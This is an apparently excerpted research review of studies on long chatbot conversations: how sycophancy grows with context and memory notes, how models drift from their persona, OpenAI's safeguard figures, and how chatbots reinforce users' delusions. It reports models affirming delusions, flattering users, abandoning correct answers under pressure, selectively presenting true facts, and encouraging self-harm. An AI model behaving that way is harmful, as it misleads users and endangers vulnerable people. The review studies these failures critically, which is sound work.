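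Changes in the 300 donors themselves may therefore explain part of what happened, along with a warmer and more forward product and a sample of committed users. The chatbot's adaptation to each user, for instance through memory, may also have contributed. The donated chats can't show how much each of these mattered or how many ordinary users have moved towards more personal use.

### Do experienced users get better at it?

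Anthropic (2026) examined one week of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The company used Claude to judge success. The gap was about 3 points among people with the same kind of task, and about 4 after the company also adjusted for factors such as country and choice of model.

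Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing, but warns that early adopters may have been more skilled from the start and that people who got poor results may have left. The Copilot study makes both concerns more plausible, because its heavy users stood out from their first conversations and individuals' rate of completed tasks rose by at most 2%. The measure of completed tasks is also unreliable. Two people who checked a sample of the labels on WildChat chats agreed only 62% of the time, and the classifier often marked a conversation as incomplete because the user had said "Hi" and asked for nothing. To find out whether people improve, a company would need to follow the same users from their first day and include those who quit.

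### Picking up a chatbot's words

Some language models overuse certain words, most famously "delve". If such a word becomes more common in writing, people may have adopted it, or they may have pasted in text that a model wrote. The 2026 paper *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that models revising an essay replaced far more of the writer's words than human revisers did. Unscripted speech is therefore better evidence of which words people have adopted.

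The clearest evidence about individuals comes from an experiment with 496 people, reported in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms chosen at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

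Because the word each person encountered was chosen at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But the test came minutes after the game, so it can't show whether people still prefer "mug" a month later. It also used ordinary words that everyone already knew. People pick up words from one another too, and Yakura and colleagues describe the effect as similar in size to those in studies of human conversation.

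To study trends in public language, the same researchers analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, and they have since extended the analysis to April 2026. They compared the use of "delve" with a combination of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than this comparison predicted, but slightly less common than predicted in sports podcasts. In science and technology podcasts, it later fell to 15% below the prediction. By then the word was widely known as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models used it less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common than predicted.

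A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a weaker pattern in 22.1 million words of conversational podcasts from before and after 2022. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common overall, while their synonyms barely changed. Fourteen of the twenty became more common and six became less common, including "crucial", which dropped by a quarter.

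Neither podcast study followed individual speakers, so new guests or new subjects could account for some of the change. Anderson and colleagues took the same number of episodes of each podcast from both periods, but episode lengths changed, and Lex Fridman's podcast went from about 21% of the words in the earlier period to 31% in the later one. "Align", one of the words that rose significantly, is also a technical term in AI, which science and technology podcasts presumably discussed more after 2022.

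The experiment makes it plausible that chatbots contributed to the public trend, but it doesn't show that people are starting to sound alike. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) points out that a speaker can adopt a model's word while the population keeps using all the alternatives. The affected vocabulary is also small. In scientific writing, where the influence of language models is easiest to see, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) puts it at slightly over a thousand words. Their popularity rises and falls as the models change.

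None of these studies measured opinions, and people switch from "cup" to "mug" much more easily than they change their minds. Trials that randomly assign people to different models provide better evidence on opinions. In the month-long steering-vector trial, for instance, people who talked to relationship-seeking models became more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. This is an effect on individuals, but it concerns only a single belief about AI itself. By contrast, if a survey found that ChatGPT users' political views had moved closer to the model's answers over two years, researchers would still have to check whether the same people had changed their minds or people who already held those views had started using ChatGPT.

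## Testing how a model's answers change over a long conversation

A chatbot's answers can change during a long conversation even if the user's habits don't. These changes are much easier to test than changes in people, because researchers can ask the same model the same question twice and vary only the context. Models choose words partly at random, so researchers need several answers in each context, but any consistent difference must come from the context.

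### One question in four contexts

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to skip his sister's graduation. Researchers can put his question to the model in four ways.

| What comes before the question | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | This is the starting point |
| Filler, meaning long conversations that have nothing to do with him | Against nothing: the effect of length alone |
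| His own past conversations | Against filler: the effect of what he and the chatbot said |
| A short profile distilled from those conversations | Against the conversations: the effect of turning them into notes |

The last comparison is the least well controlled, because a profile is much shorter than the conversations and usually comes with an instruction to use it.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) ran all four versions in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a study chatbot their everyday questions, averaging 90 queries each. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's queries in one continuous conversation. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic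 if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Estimated rise with the user's conversations | Estimated rise with a stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 points | 45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 points | 33 points |
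| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

These rises are in percentage points, although Jain and colleagues write them as percentages. With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore failed to criticise the user in roughly 75% of its answers. Because of how the researchers set up their regression, the figures strictly apply only to the eight of the 38 participants who were neither men nor liberals. Gender and politics made no significant difference, but a study this small could have missed a fairly large one.

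Filler alone raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. For the first two, these increases are close to the effect of the users' own conversations, so most of that effect may come from length rather than from the user. The figures for Llama are less reliable because it produced gibberish with 55% of the filler texts and 38% of the users' conversations, which the researchers had to exclude.

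The user was in the wrong in all ten conflicts, so the test can't distinguish a model that has become worse at judging behaviour from one that has become more lenient towards everybody. Adding some conflicts in which the user had done nothing wrong would help, for the same reason that a test of trust needs both right and wrong advice.

### Agreeing with users and mirroring their politics

Jain and colleagues tested separately whether models adopt a user's political outlook. A model can do this without flattering the user, for instance by choosing a tax policy that conservatives would like when a conservative asks for an example. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one possible government policy on each of ten subjects, with and without each participant's conversations as context. Participants rated both answers on a four-point scale for similarity to their own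 views.

Having the conversations as context made no significant difference on average, but answers did move towards the participant's views when the model could work out what those views were. The researchers had each model guess the participant's politics, and participants rated how accurate the guess was. When the guess was very accurate, answers moved towards the participant's views by about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, compared with when the model made no guess.

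The two kinds of sycophancy therefore seem to have different causes. Irrelevant text made some models more agreeable, but political mirroring required information about the user. A model that passes a test for flattery could still give a liberal and a conservative different accounts of the same subject. This is not clearly a fault when a user asks for policy ideas, since they may want ones they would support. It is harder to defend when the user asks for a neutral explanation.

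### What a memory system leaves out

All five of these models date from 2025 and have successors. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in March 2026 on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generated short conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science or medicine, or a moral view that would excuse something most people consider wrong. The model then had to answer a related question. The researchers counted how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it answered correctly without any context.

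On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation as context. With only the notes from a commercial memory system, it switched between 18.1% and 41.2% of the time, depending on which of three systems made the notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time with the whole conversation and 40.2% of the time with notes from Mem0, one of the three systems. On science and medicine questions, GPT-5.2 switched less than 4% of the time with every memory system.

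Mem0's notes for a moral question averaged only 47 tokens, or a few dozen words. Such short notes can have more influence than the full conversation because Mem0 tended to keep only the user's belief and omit the assistant's objections. Mem0's results were nearly the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7%) or criticised them (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% if the user had accepted the criticism, because the notes then included the user's change of mind.

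Bensal and colleagues also varied the notes and the accompanying prompt separately, which Jain and colleagues had not done. On the moral questions, the rates were:

| | Minimal prompt | Prompt written for memories |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Replacing a conversation with notes adds 10 to 15 points, while presenting it as a set of memories adds about 9.

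Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on Mem0, whose rate on the moral questions was initially 41.0%. Warning the model that memories might be only opinions reduced the rate to 26.5%. Including the assistant's messages when making the notes reduced it to 20.3%, although the notes often attributed the assistant's correction to the user. Replacing the notes with a summary of both the user's and the assistant's messages worked best, reducing the rate to 12.8%. The summary also did slightly better than Mem0 on a separate test of factual recall. The researchers expect such summaries to get worse over many sessions, as old and new claims accumulate and contradict each other.

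Removing memory altogether would also make some answers worse, because users' correct stored beliefs led models to correct between 72% and 87% of their wrong answers on moral questions. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether a system can tell when a memory should guide an answer. A note that someone is a vegetarian should change the recipes they get, but not the answer to whether meat contains iron. Besides beliefs, *PersistBench* (2026) includes notes about a user's self-image and claims of expertise, either of which can lead a model to defer to the user.

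### Profiles that did not increase agreement

Giving a model more information about a user doesn't always make it more compliant. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models a question with and without a 100–150-word description of an invented user. Another model then compared the two answers, so a result of 50% means the description had no effect.

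Answers with the description were usually more comforting and more tentative than answers without it. On personal advice, though, they were more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8% of pairs, so they challenged it more often. On moral conflicts from Reddit, the description made no difference to how much blame the user got (50.3%).

The Reddit result seems inconsistent with the large rises that Jain and colleagues found for stored profiles, since both studies used posts from the same forum. One likely reason is that Jain and colleagues told the models to personalise their answers, while Kelley and Riedl gave no guidance on using the description. Kelley and Riedl's descriptions were also random combinations of traits, whereas a stored profile drawn from two weeks of real questions may include opinions and worries that are relevant to the conflict in a post.

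In one study, the control text was a 136-word description of Washington, DC, and it had no effect in a debate task. The filler text in another study did have an effect, but it was as long as the participants' conversations, which averaged more than 34,000 tokens. A short control text can help show that a model responds to personal details, but it can't rule out an effect of length.

### Does drift settle or keep growing?

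These tests compare contexts at a single moment, while research on context drift follows a model turn by turn as it departs from its original instructions. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a fixed level, even though each flawed reply becomes part of the context for the next one and might be expected to make the drift worse.

They measured drift by comparing a model with a reference, GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation. At every step, each model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence sums up how different the two sets of probabilities are:

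D = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

Here *y* is a possible next token, *q*(*y*) is its probability according to the tested model, *p*(*y*) is its probability according to the reference, and Σ means adding up over all possible tokens. The result is zero if the models agree exactly. Dongre and colleagues then describe how this divergence changes from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

- Dₜ is the divergence at turn *t*, and Dₜ₊₁ is the divergence at the next turn.
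- gₜ(Dₜ) is the systematic change, which depends on how large the divergence already is.
- ηₜ is random variation, which stays within a fixed limit.
- δₜ is the reduction from an intervention such as a reminder of the goal, and is zero if there is none.

Whether divergence levels off depends on *g*, the systematic change. If *g* = 3 − 0.5D, and we ignore random variation and reminders, divergence rises quickly at first, but each rise is half the size of the last. It approaches 6, where *g* = 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0. If *g* is always 3, divergence keeps growing at the same rate.

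| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence if g = 3 − 0.5D | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.63 | 5.81 |
| Divergence if g = 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

In the first case, if a reminder subtracts 1 from the divergence at every turn, the divergence settles at 4 instead of 6. A single reminder reduces it for a few turns, but it then climbs back towards 6. If the equation is right, a product would have to keep repeating its reminders.

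Dongre and colleagues tested three fairly small open models on two tasks. In one, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, while the user asked for an increasingly chatty style. In the other, the models played shop or airline customers, each with a set goal. Divergence stayed within a limited range in both tasks. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%. The reminders also raised a judge model's rating of how well the customers kept to their role and goal from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

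The evidence that something pulls the models back is weaker than it looks. The researchers plotted each change in divergence against the current divergence and took a downward slope as a sign of a restoring force. But a number that varies at random around a fixed average also gives a slope of about −1, because of regression to the mean. For the largest model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, the slope without reminders was −1.05. This slope is consistent with drift not growing, but it doesn't show that anything corrected the drift.

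Some of the other estimates are odd. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44, which, taken literally, means divergence would swing more and more widely and never settle. An eight-turn conversation provides only seven changes to fit, which may explain such values. Dongre and colleagues say that reminders consistently lowered the settling level, but their estimate for LLaMA-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

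Even if the evidence for an equilibrium were sound, it would not be reassuring by itself, because a model can settle at a level that is already bad. The reference model, GPT-4.1, also had the conversation as context, so if both models gave in to the user in the same way, the divergence between them would stay low.

### Ten rounds of disagreement

Kelley and Riedl tested more directly whether a model gives in. They had two copies of the same model, Qwen3 235B, debate subjects such as biofuels for ten rounds. One copy defended an assigned position and the other kept disagreeing. After each round, a judge model recorded whether the defender had changed sides. The odds that it had changed rose by about 65% per round. In a second test, a simulated user had a long-term goal but kept pressing for an easier option that would undermine it. The model increasingly went along with the easier option.

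Giving the defender a description of its opponent did not significantly change how often it switched sides. The defender switched significantly more often when the opponent argued from personal experience, such as how an issue had affected their family. A moving story may have more influence on a model than a stored profile. However, the defender's instructions allowed it to reconsider if the arguments were compelling, and these debates have no agreed answer, so some of the switching may have been reasonable.

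Tests with known answers avoid that problem. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of the answers. Telling the model it was wrong, whether or not it was, changed 15% to 34%.

Jittham reports that this second kind of challenge reduced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on average. But the models gave up a right answer in 19.4% of cases and a wrong one in only 6.1%, which implies a loss of about 13 points. Accuracy clearly fell, but it is unclear by how much. The test also used only one challenge, so it didn't measure whether a model that resists the first would resist the tenth.

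### Changes in the model's persona

Developers train a chatbot to behave like a certain kind of character, usually a helpful, level-headed assistant. Persona drift is a gradual departure from that character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that in 2024 Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures persona drift along a direction in the model's activations, similar to the steering vectors used to make a chatbot warmer or colder. One end of this axis corresponds to the usual assistant character and the other to characters unlike it. The researchers ran 100 conversations of each type, up to 15 turns long, with GPT-5 as the user and Qwen 3 32B as the assistant, and tracked the assistant's position on the axis.

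The model drifted only slightly in conversations about coding or writing. It moved much further from the assistant end when users were working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI systems are self-aware, even though nobody was trying to trick it into misbehaving. A developer who tested long conversations only on programming tasks could conclude that its model was stable and miss the drift in the conversations where users are most vulnerable.

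A move along the axis is not necessarily a fault. Someone in distress needs a different manner from someone fixing a spreadsheet, and a good reply to the person in distress may well look less like a typical assistant's. To show harm, researchers would also have to find that the model's answers got worse as it moved, for example that it became less likely to recommend professional help.

### What OpenAI reports about its safeguards

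In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that this sort of deterioration can happen in ChatGPT. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against the safeguards. The company did not say how often this happened.

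Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause failures, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. A low rate can still affect many people, since OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. What counts as a failure is also somewhat uncertain, because clinicians who rated the models' answers on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

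OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) gave figures for a further update, which trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up gradually.

| Improvement in safe responses | Within one long conversation | Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A rise from 40% to 60% safe responses and a rise from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements, but the first leaves four times as many unsafe responses as the second.

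As part of the update, a separate model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. These summaries carry warnings from one conversation to the next, whereas the notes in Bensal and colleagues' tests made models more likely to repeat a user's mistake. OpenAI's evaluations gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, so some of them contain errors. A summary that wrongly records an intention to harm someone could make later replies needlessly guarded.

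OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is typically not apparent from any single message. OpenAI ran the tests with and without safety information from other conversations, and reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on every set. The method is similar to the with-and-without-context test that academic researchers use, but the model is much more recent.

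In all of these evaluations, OpenAI chose the conversations and set the standard for a safe answer. An outside tester could check the results by making the same risky request at turns 5, 50 and 200 and reporting the rate of unsafe answers at each point. The test should include both emotional and practical conversations, and should be run once with memory on and once with it off.

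## Identifying conversations that reinforce false beliefs

When a model gives in to a user during a long conversation, the user may become more confident in a false belief. In the most serious cases the belief is a delusion, which psychiatrists define as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Users have become convinced that they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, that someone was watching them, or that the chatbot was conscious. Journalists call this "AI psychosis", but psychosis usually also involves hallucinations or disordered thinking, and most reported cases have neither. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that the term is not a recognised diagnosis and that nobody has yet established a causal link.

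### The proposed feedback loop

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot:

1. A user voices a belief, for example that her colleagues are shutting her out.
2. The chatbot affirms the belief and elaborates on it, partly because training on people's ratings rewards agreeable replies.
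3. The user grows more confident. People give extra weight to whatever fits their suspicions, and a fluent reply can feel like an independent second opinion.
4. Her next message puts the belief more strongly. It joins the chatbot's own affirmation in the context, so the next reply is likely to go further.

There is good evidence that chatbots affirm false beliefs and that earlier messages change their later replies, both of which researchers can test directly. The evidence that users become more confident in those beliefs is much weaker, because it would be unethical to try to make anyone delusional. People who discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot did become surer that they were right, but being sure you are right in a quarrel is very different from having a delusion.

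Dohnány and colleagues simulated the loop in 300 ten-turn conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a worried employee and the other the chatbot. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. This is weak evidence about people, because no human took part and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The researchers also call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

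### Chat logs from 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the chat histories of 19 users, one of whom died by suicide. The users or their families supplied the logs. Some responded to a call for users who felt a chatbot had harmed them, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports such users. Journalists had already written about several of the cases. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

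A language model checked the messages for 28 features, some of which apply only to users and some only to chatbots.

| Average share of a participant's messages | From the chatbot | From the user |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a delusion | 29.4% | 15.5% |
| Treating the chatbot as sentient | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Expressing romantic interest | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| Giving the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | not coded |

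Averaging over participants keeps the results from mostly reflecting two people, who account for almost half of all the messages. The researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion and had no comparison group of unharmed users, so the 29.4% describes severe cases, not conversations in general.

The language model's labels are also imperfect. When people checked 560 of them, the labels matched the majority view 78% of the time. People agreed with nine of the 12 labels that said a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, but with only three of the ten that said it had facilitated self-harm. The paper's estimate that chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of users' suicidal messages may therefore be too high. The paper is also inconsistent about how often chatbots encouraged violence after a violent message, giving 17% in one place and one-third in another.

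Conversations continued more than twice as long on average after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative point. Romance may keep people talking, or it may be more likely to arise when people are already absorbed in the conversation.

### Who influences whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same people's logs to estimate how far each side's delusional messages made later ones more likely. For each message, their model calculates

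log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

- α is the speaker's starting tendency.
- z₁ is the accumulated influence of the other side's delusional messages, and z₂ that of the speaker's own. Each rises with every new delusional message and then fades.
- β₁ and β₂ set how strongly each influence counts.

The half-life is the number of the affected speaker's turns in which an influence fades by half.

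| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but only about 5% of that effect remains two turns later. The chatbot's own earlier statements do more to keep the delusion going, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message will endorse a delusion. A safety test should therefore check both whether a chatbot avoids bad replies and whether it can correct itself after giving one.

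When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the logs significantly worse. This is the most direct evidence that users' beliefs respond to chatbots, but it comes from the order of messages rather than an experiment. A user who was sleeping less each night might have sent more and more delusional messages whatever the chatbot replied. The labelling model also received the three messages before each one it labelled, which could make neighbouring labels more alike than they should be. Because the labels are based only on what people wrote, they don't measure how firmly people believed it.

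### One history, five models

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto et al., 2026) tested whether accumulated context alone changes a model's replies. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. The team then gave five models the same worrying messages after none of this conversation, its first 50 turns, or all of it. One message proposed stopping psychiatric medication. Raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as adding new delusional content, and on four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help.

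| Model | Average risk | Average safety | As the history grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose and safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose and risk fell slightly |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it, while the two safer models improved with context, so the direction of the effect depends on the model. A short test would have made GPT-4o look safer than it was and missed the improvement in the two safer models. The study used a single invented history and, with few exceptions, one reply per model and message. It had no long but harmless conversation for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

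*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 real users instead of an invented history. For each user message, the researchers gave a newer model the original conversation up to that point and scored its one reply, which they did not add to the later conversation. Delusional behaviour, including claims of sentience, appeared in 86.2% of the original replies. Among the newer models, the rate ranged from 11.2% for GPT-5.4 mini to about 70% for one version of Grok 4.20.

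Part of that drop comes from how the researchers chose the excerpts, not from progress. They picked ones in which the chatbot behaved badly, so regression to the mean would make almost any new attempt look better. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored only 50.3% when it answered the same messages again, so that is the fair comparison for GPT-5.4's 15.6%.

Longer conversation histories made GPT-5.4 behave worse. An extra 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for how the chatbot had behaved in those messages. With an extra 350 messages, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

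This seems to contradict the improvement that Nicholls and colleagues found in GPT-5.2 Instant. The studies tested different models, but they also used different conversation histories. By the end of the invented history, Lee believes he can edit reality, which may be blatant enough to trigger a model's safeguards. A hundred more messages from a real log may contain nothing so obvious. A dramatic script may therefore make a model look safer than it would be in a real conversation.

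### How true facts can mislead a careful reasoner

Even a healthy, careful user can end up with a false belief. In an invented example, a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a factory is polluting her river, but it isn't. Every day her chatbot finds two accurate test reports and tells her about one. Of all the reports, 40% are worrying, perhaps after heavy rain, whereas 60% would be if the factory were polluting.

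She should update her odds of pollution using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, multiplying them by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 after each worrying report and dividing them by 1.5 after each reassuring one. Suppose she voices her suspicion every day for 25 days.

| How the chatbot chooses | Worrying reports | Reassuring reports | Odds of pollution | Her belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
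| At random | 10 | 15 | 1.5⁻⁵ ≈ 0.13 | 12% |
| A worrying one whenever there is one | 16 | 9 | 1.5⁷ ≈ 17 | 94% |

At least one of the two reports is worrying on 1 − 0.6² = 64% of days, or 16 of the 25. Everything the chatbot told her was true, and her arithmetic was correct. Her only mistake was to assume that it chose reports at random. She couldn't detect this mistake from the reports themselves, because 64% is close to the 60% she would expect if the factory really were polluting. If she knew exactly how the chatbot chose, the same 25 reports would lower her belief that the factory is polluting to about 5%.

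In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of exchange with the same 60% and 40%. (This Chandra did not lead the Microsoft study of attachment.) The simulated user starts undecided, updates her beliefs perfectly, and voices each view with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

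- If every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent facts, half the users reached that point. The rate was already above that of an impartial chatbot when only 10% of replies were sycophantic.
- Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate but did not remove the effect.
- Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but not how often, also helped. They were still at extra risk when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that the risk fell, because the flattery became easy to spot.
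- Informed users were more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that invented them, probably because selection is harder to notice.

Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist sycophancy, but that limit holds only for someone whose evidence all comes from the chatbot. The simulated user never calls her brother or looks up the reports herself, and a real person who does either might do better. The simulation shows that sycophancy can be enough to produce a false belief, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

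### The dispute over cause, and how common the signs are

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from people who had already come to harm. Researchers often don't know whether these people were ill beforehand. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses for their 19 users, and they had basic details such as age for only four. According to Nicholls and colleagues, published cases include people with earlier psychotic or mood disorders, people who used stimulants or had lost sleep, and people with no psychiatric history at all.

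Delusions have also long involved the technology of their day. A paper from 1919 described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients had similar delusions about radio and television. A delusion about a chatbot therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. But unlike a television, a chatbot answers its user and can agree with them. Reports of cases also became frequent only about a year after GPT-4o's release, following updates that made it more sycophantic. Nicholls and colleagues find the timing suggestive but can't tell whether cases increased or only the attention to them.

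| Figure | Out of how many | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly ChatGPT users, by OpenAI's 2025 estimate | Whether they were ill, and whether ChatGPT contributed |
| A "comparable" rate of severe "reality distortion potential" in Claude | Nicholls and colleagues don't say whether users or conversations | How many people this represents |
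| 38 patients whose notes suggested a chatbot may have done harm | One large psychiatric service; Moore and colleagues give no total | The rate among patients |
| Almost 300 cases | Reports to the Human Line Project, with no denominator | Almost everything about frequency |

OpenAI's 0.07% is the most useful of these figures because it has a clear denominator. With 700 million to 900 million users, it comes to between 490,000 and 630,000 people a week. But it includes everyone who shows signs of illness, whether or not a chatbot caused them. If one adult in 5,000 had a first psychotic episode each year (a rate chosen only for illustration), 700 million users would include 140,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. Three hundred reports can't show whether the actual number is higher.

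Collecting more cases won't settle the matter. OpenAI withdrew an especially sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, and could compare how often the same users showed these signs before, during and after that update. The comparison wouldn't rely on people who came forward because they had been hurt, though it wouldn't be a randomised trial.

### Recognising escalation across turns

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that each reply can look benign on its own, so reviewers need to follow the user and the chatbot separately from turn to turn. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) does this for suicidal crises. A language model rates the risk in each user message on five levels, then records whether the chatbot recognised it fully, partly or not at all. If the chatbot misses an explicit plan, the conversation can't receive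 the top rating, however good the other replies were, because an average over all the turns could hide that failure.

For delusions, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a progression from seeking patterns and validation to a fixed belief, with the chatbot as the user's only confidant. Combined with the features that Moore, Nicholls and their colleagues coded, this suggests several changes to look for:

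- The user moves from asking whether something is true to building on it.
- The chatbot stops merely agreeing and adds new claims of its own.
- Either side explains away contrary evidence.
- The user hides the belief from family or a doctor, or withdraws from them.
- The conversation turns to acting on the belief.

Some evidence that a conversation has reinforced a false belief never appears in the transcript. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask patients whether a chatbot has confirmed experiences that other people questioned, and whether they have made important decisions on its advice.

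Fiction is hard for reviewers to classify. One user in the log study began by writing stories with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Reviewers who ignore fiction would miss the start of such a case, but flagging all of it would include many novelists. Even with written definitions, people agreed only moderately on which user messages endorsed a delusion (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

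Reviewers also miss a lot when they look at one conversation at a time. The median conversation in the logs had 14 messages, but many users had hundreds of conversations. One user asked the chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into new conversations, so the pattern carried over. To see such a pattern, a reviewer has to follow the user across conversations, which considerably reduces the user's privacy.

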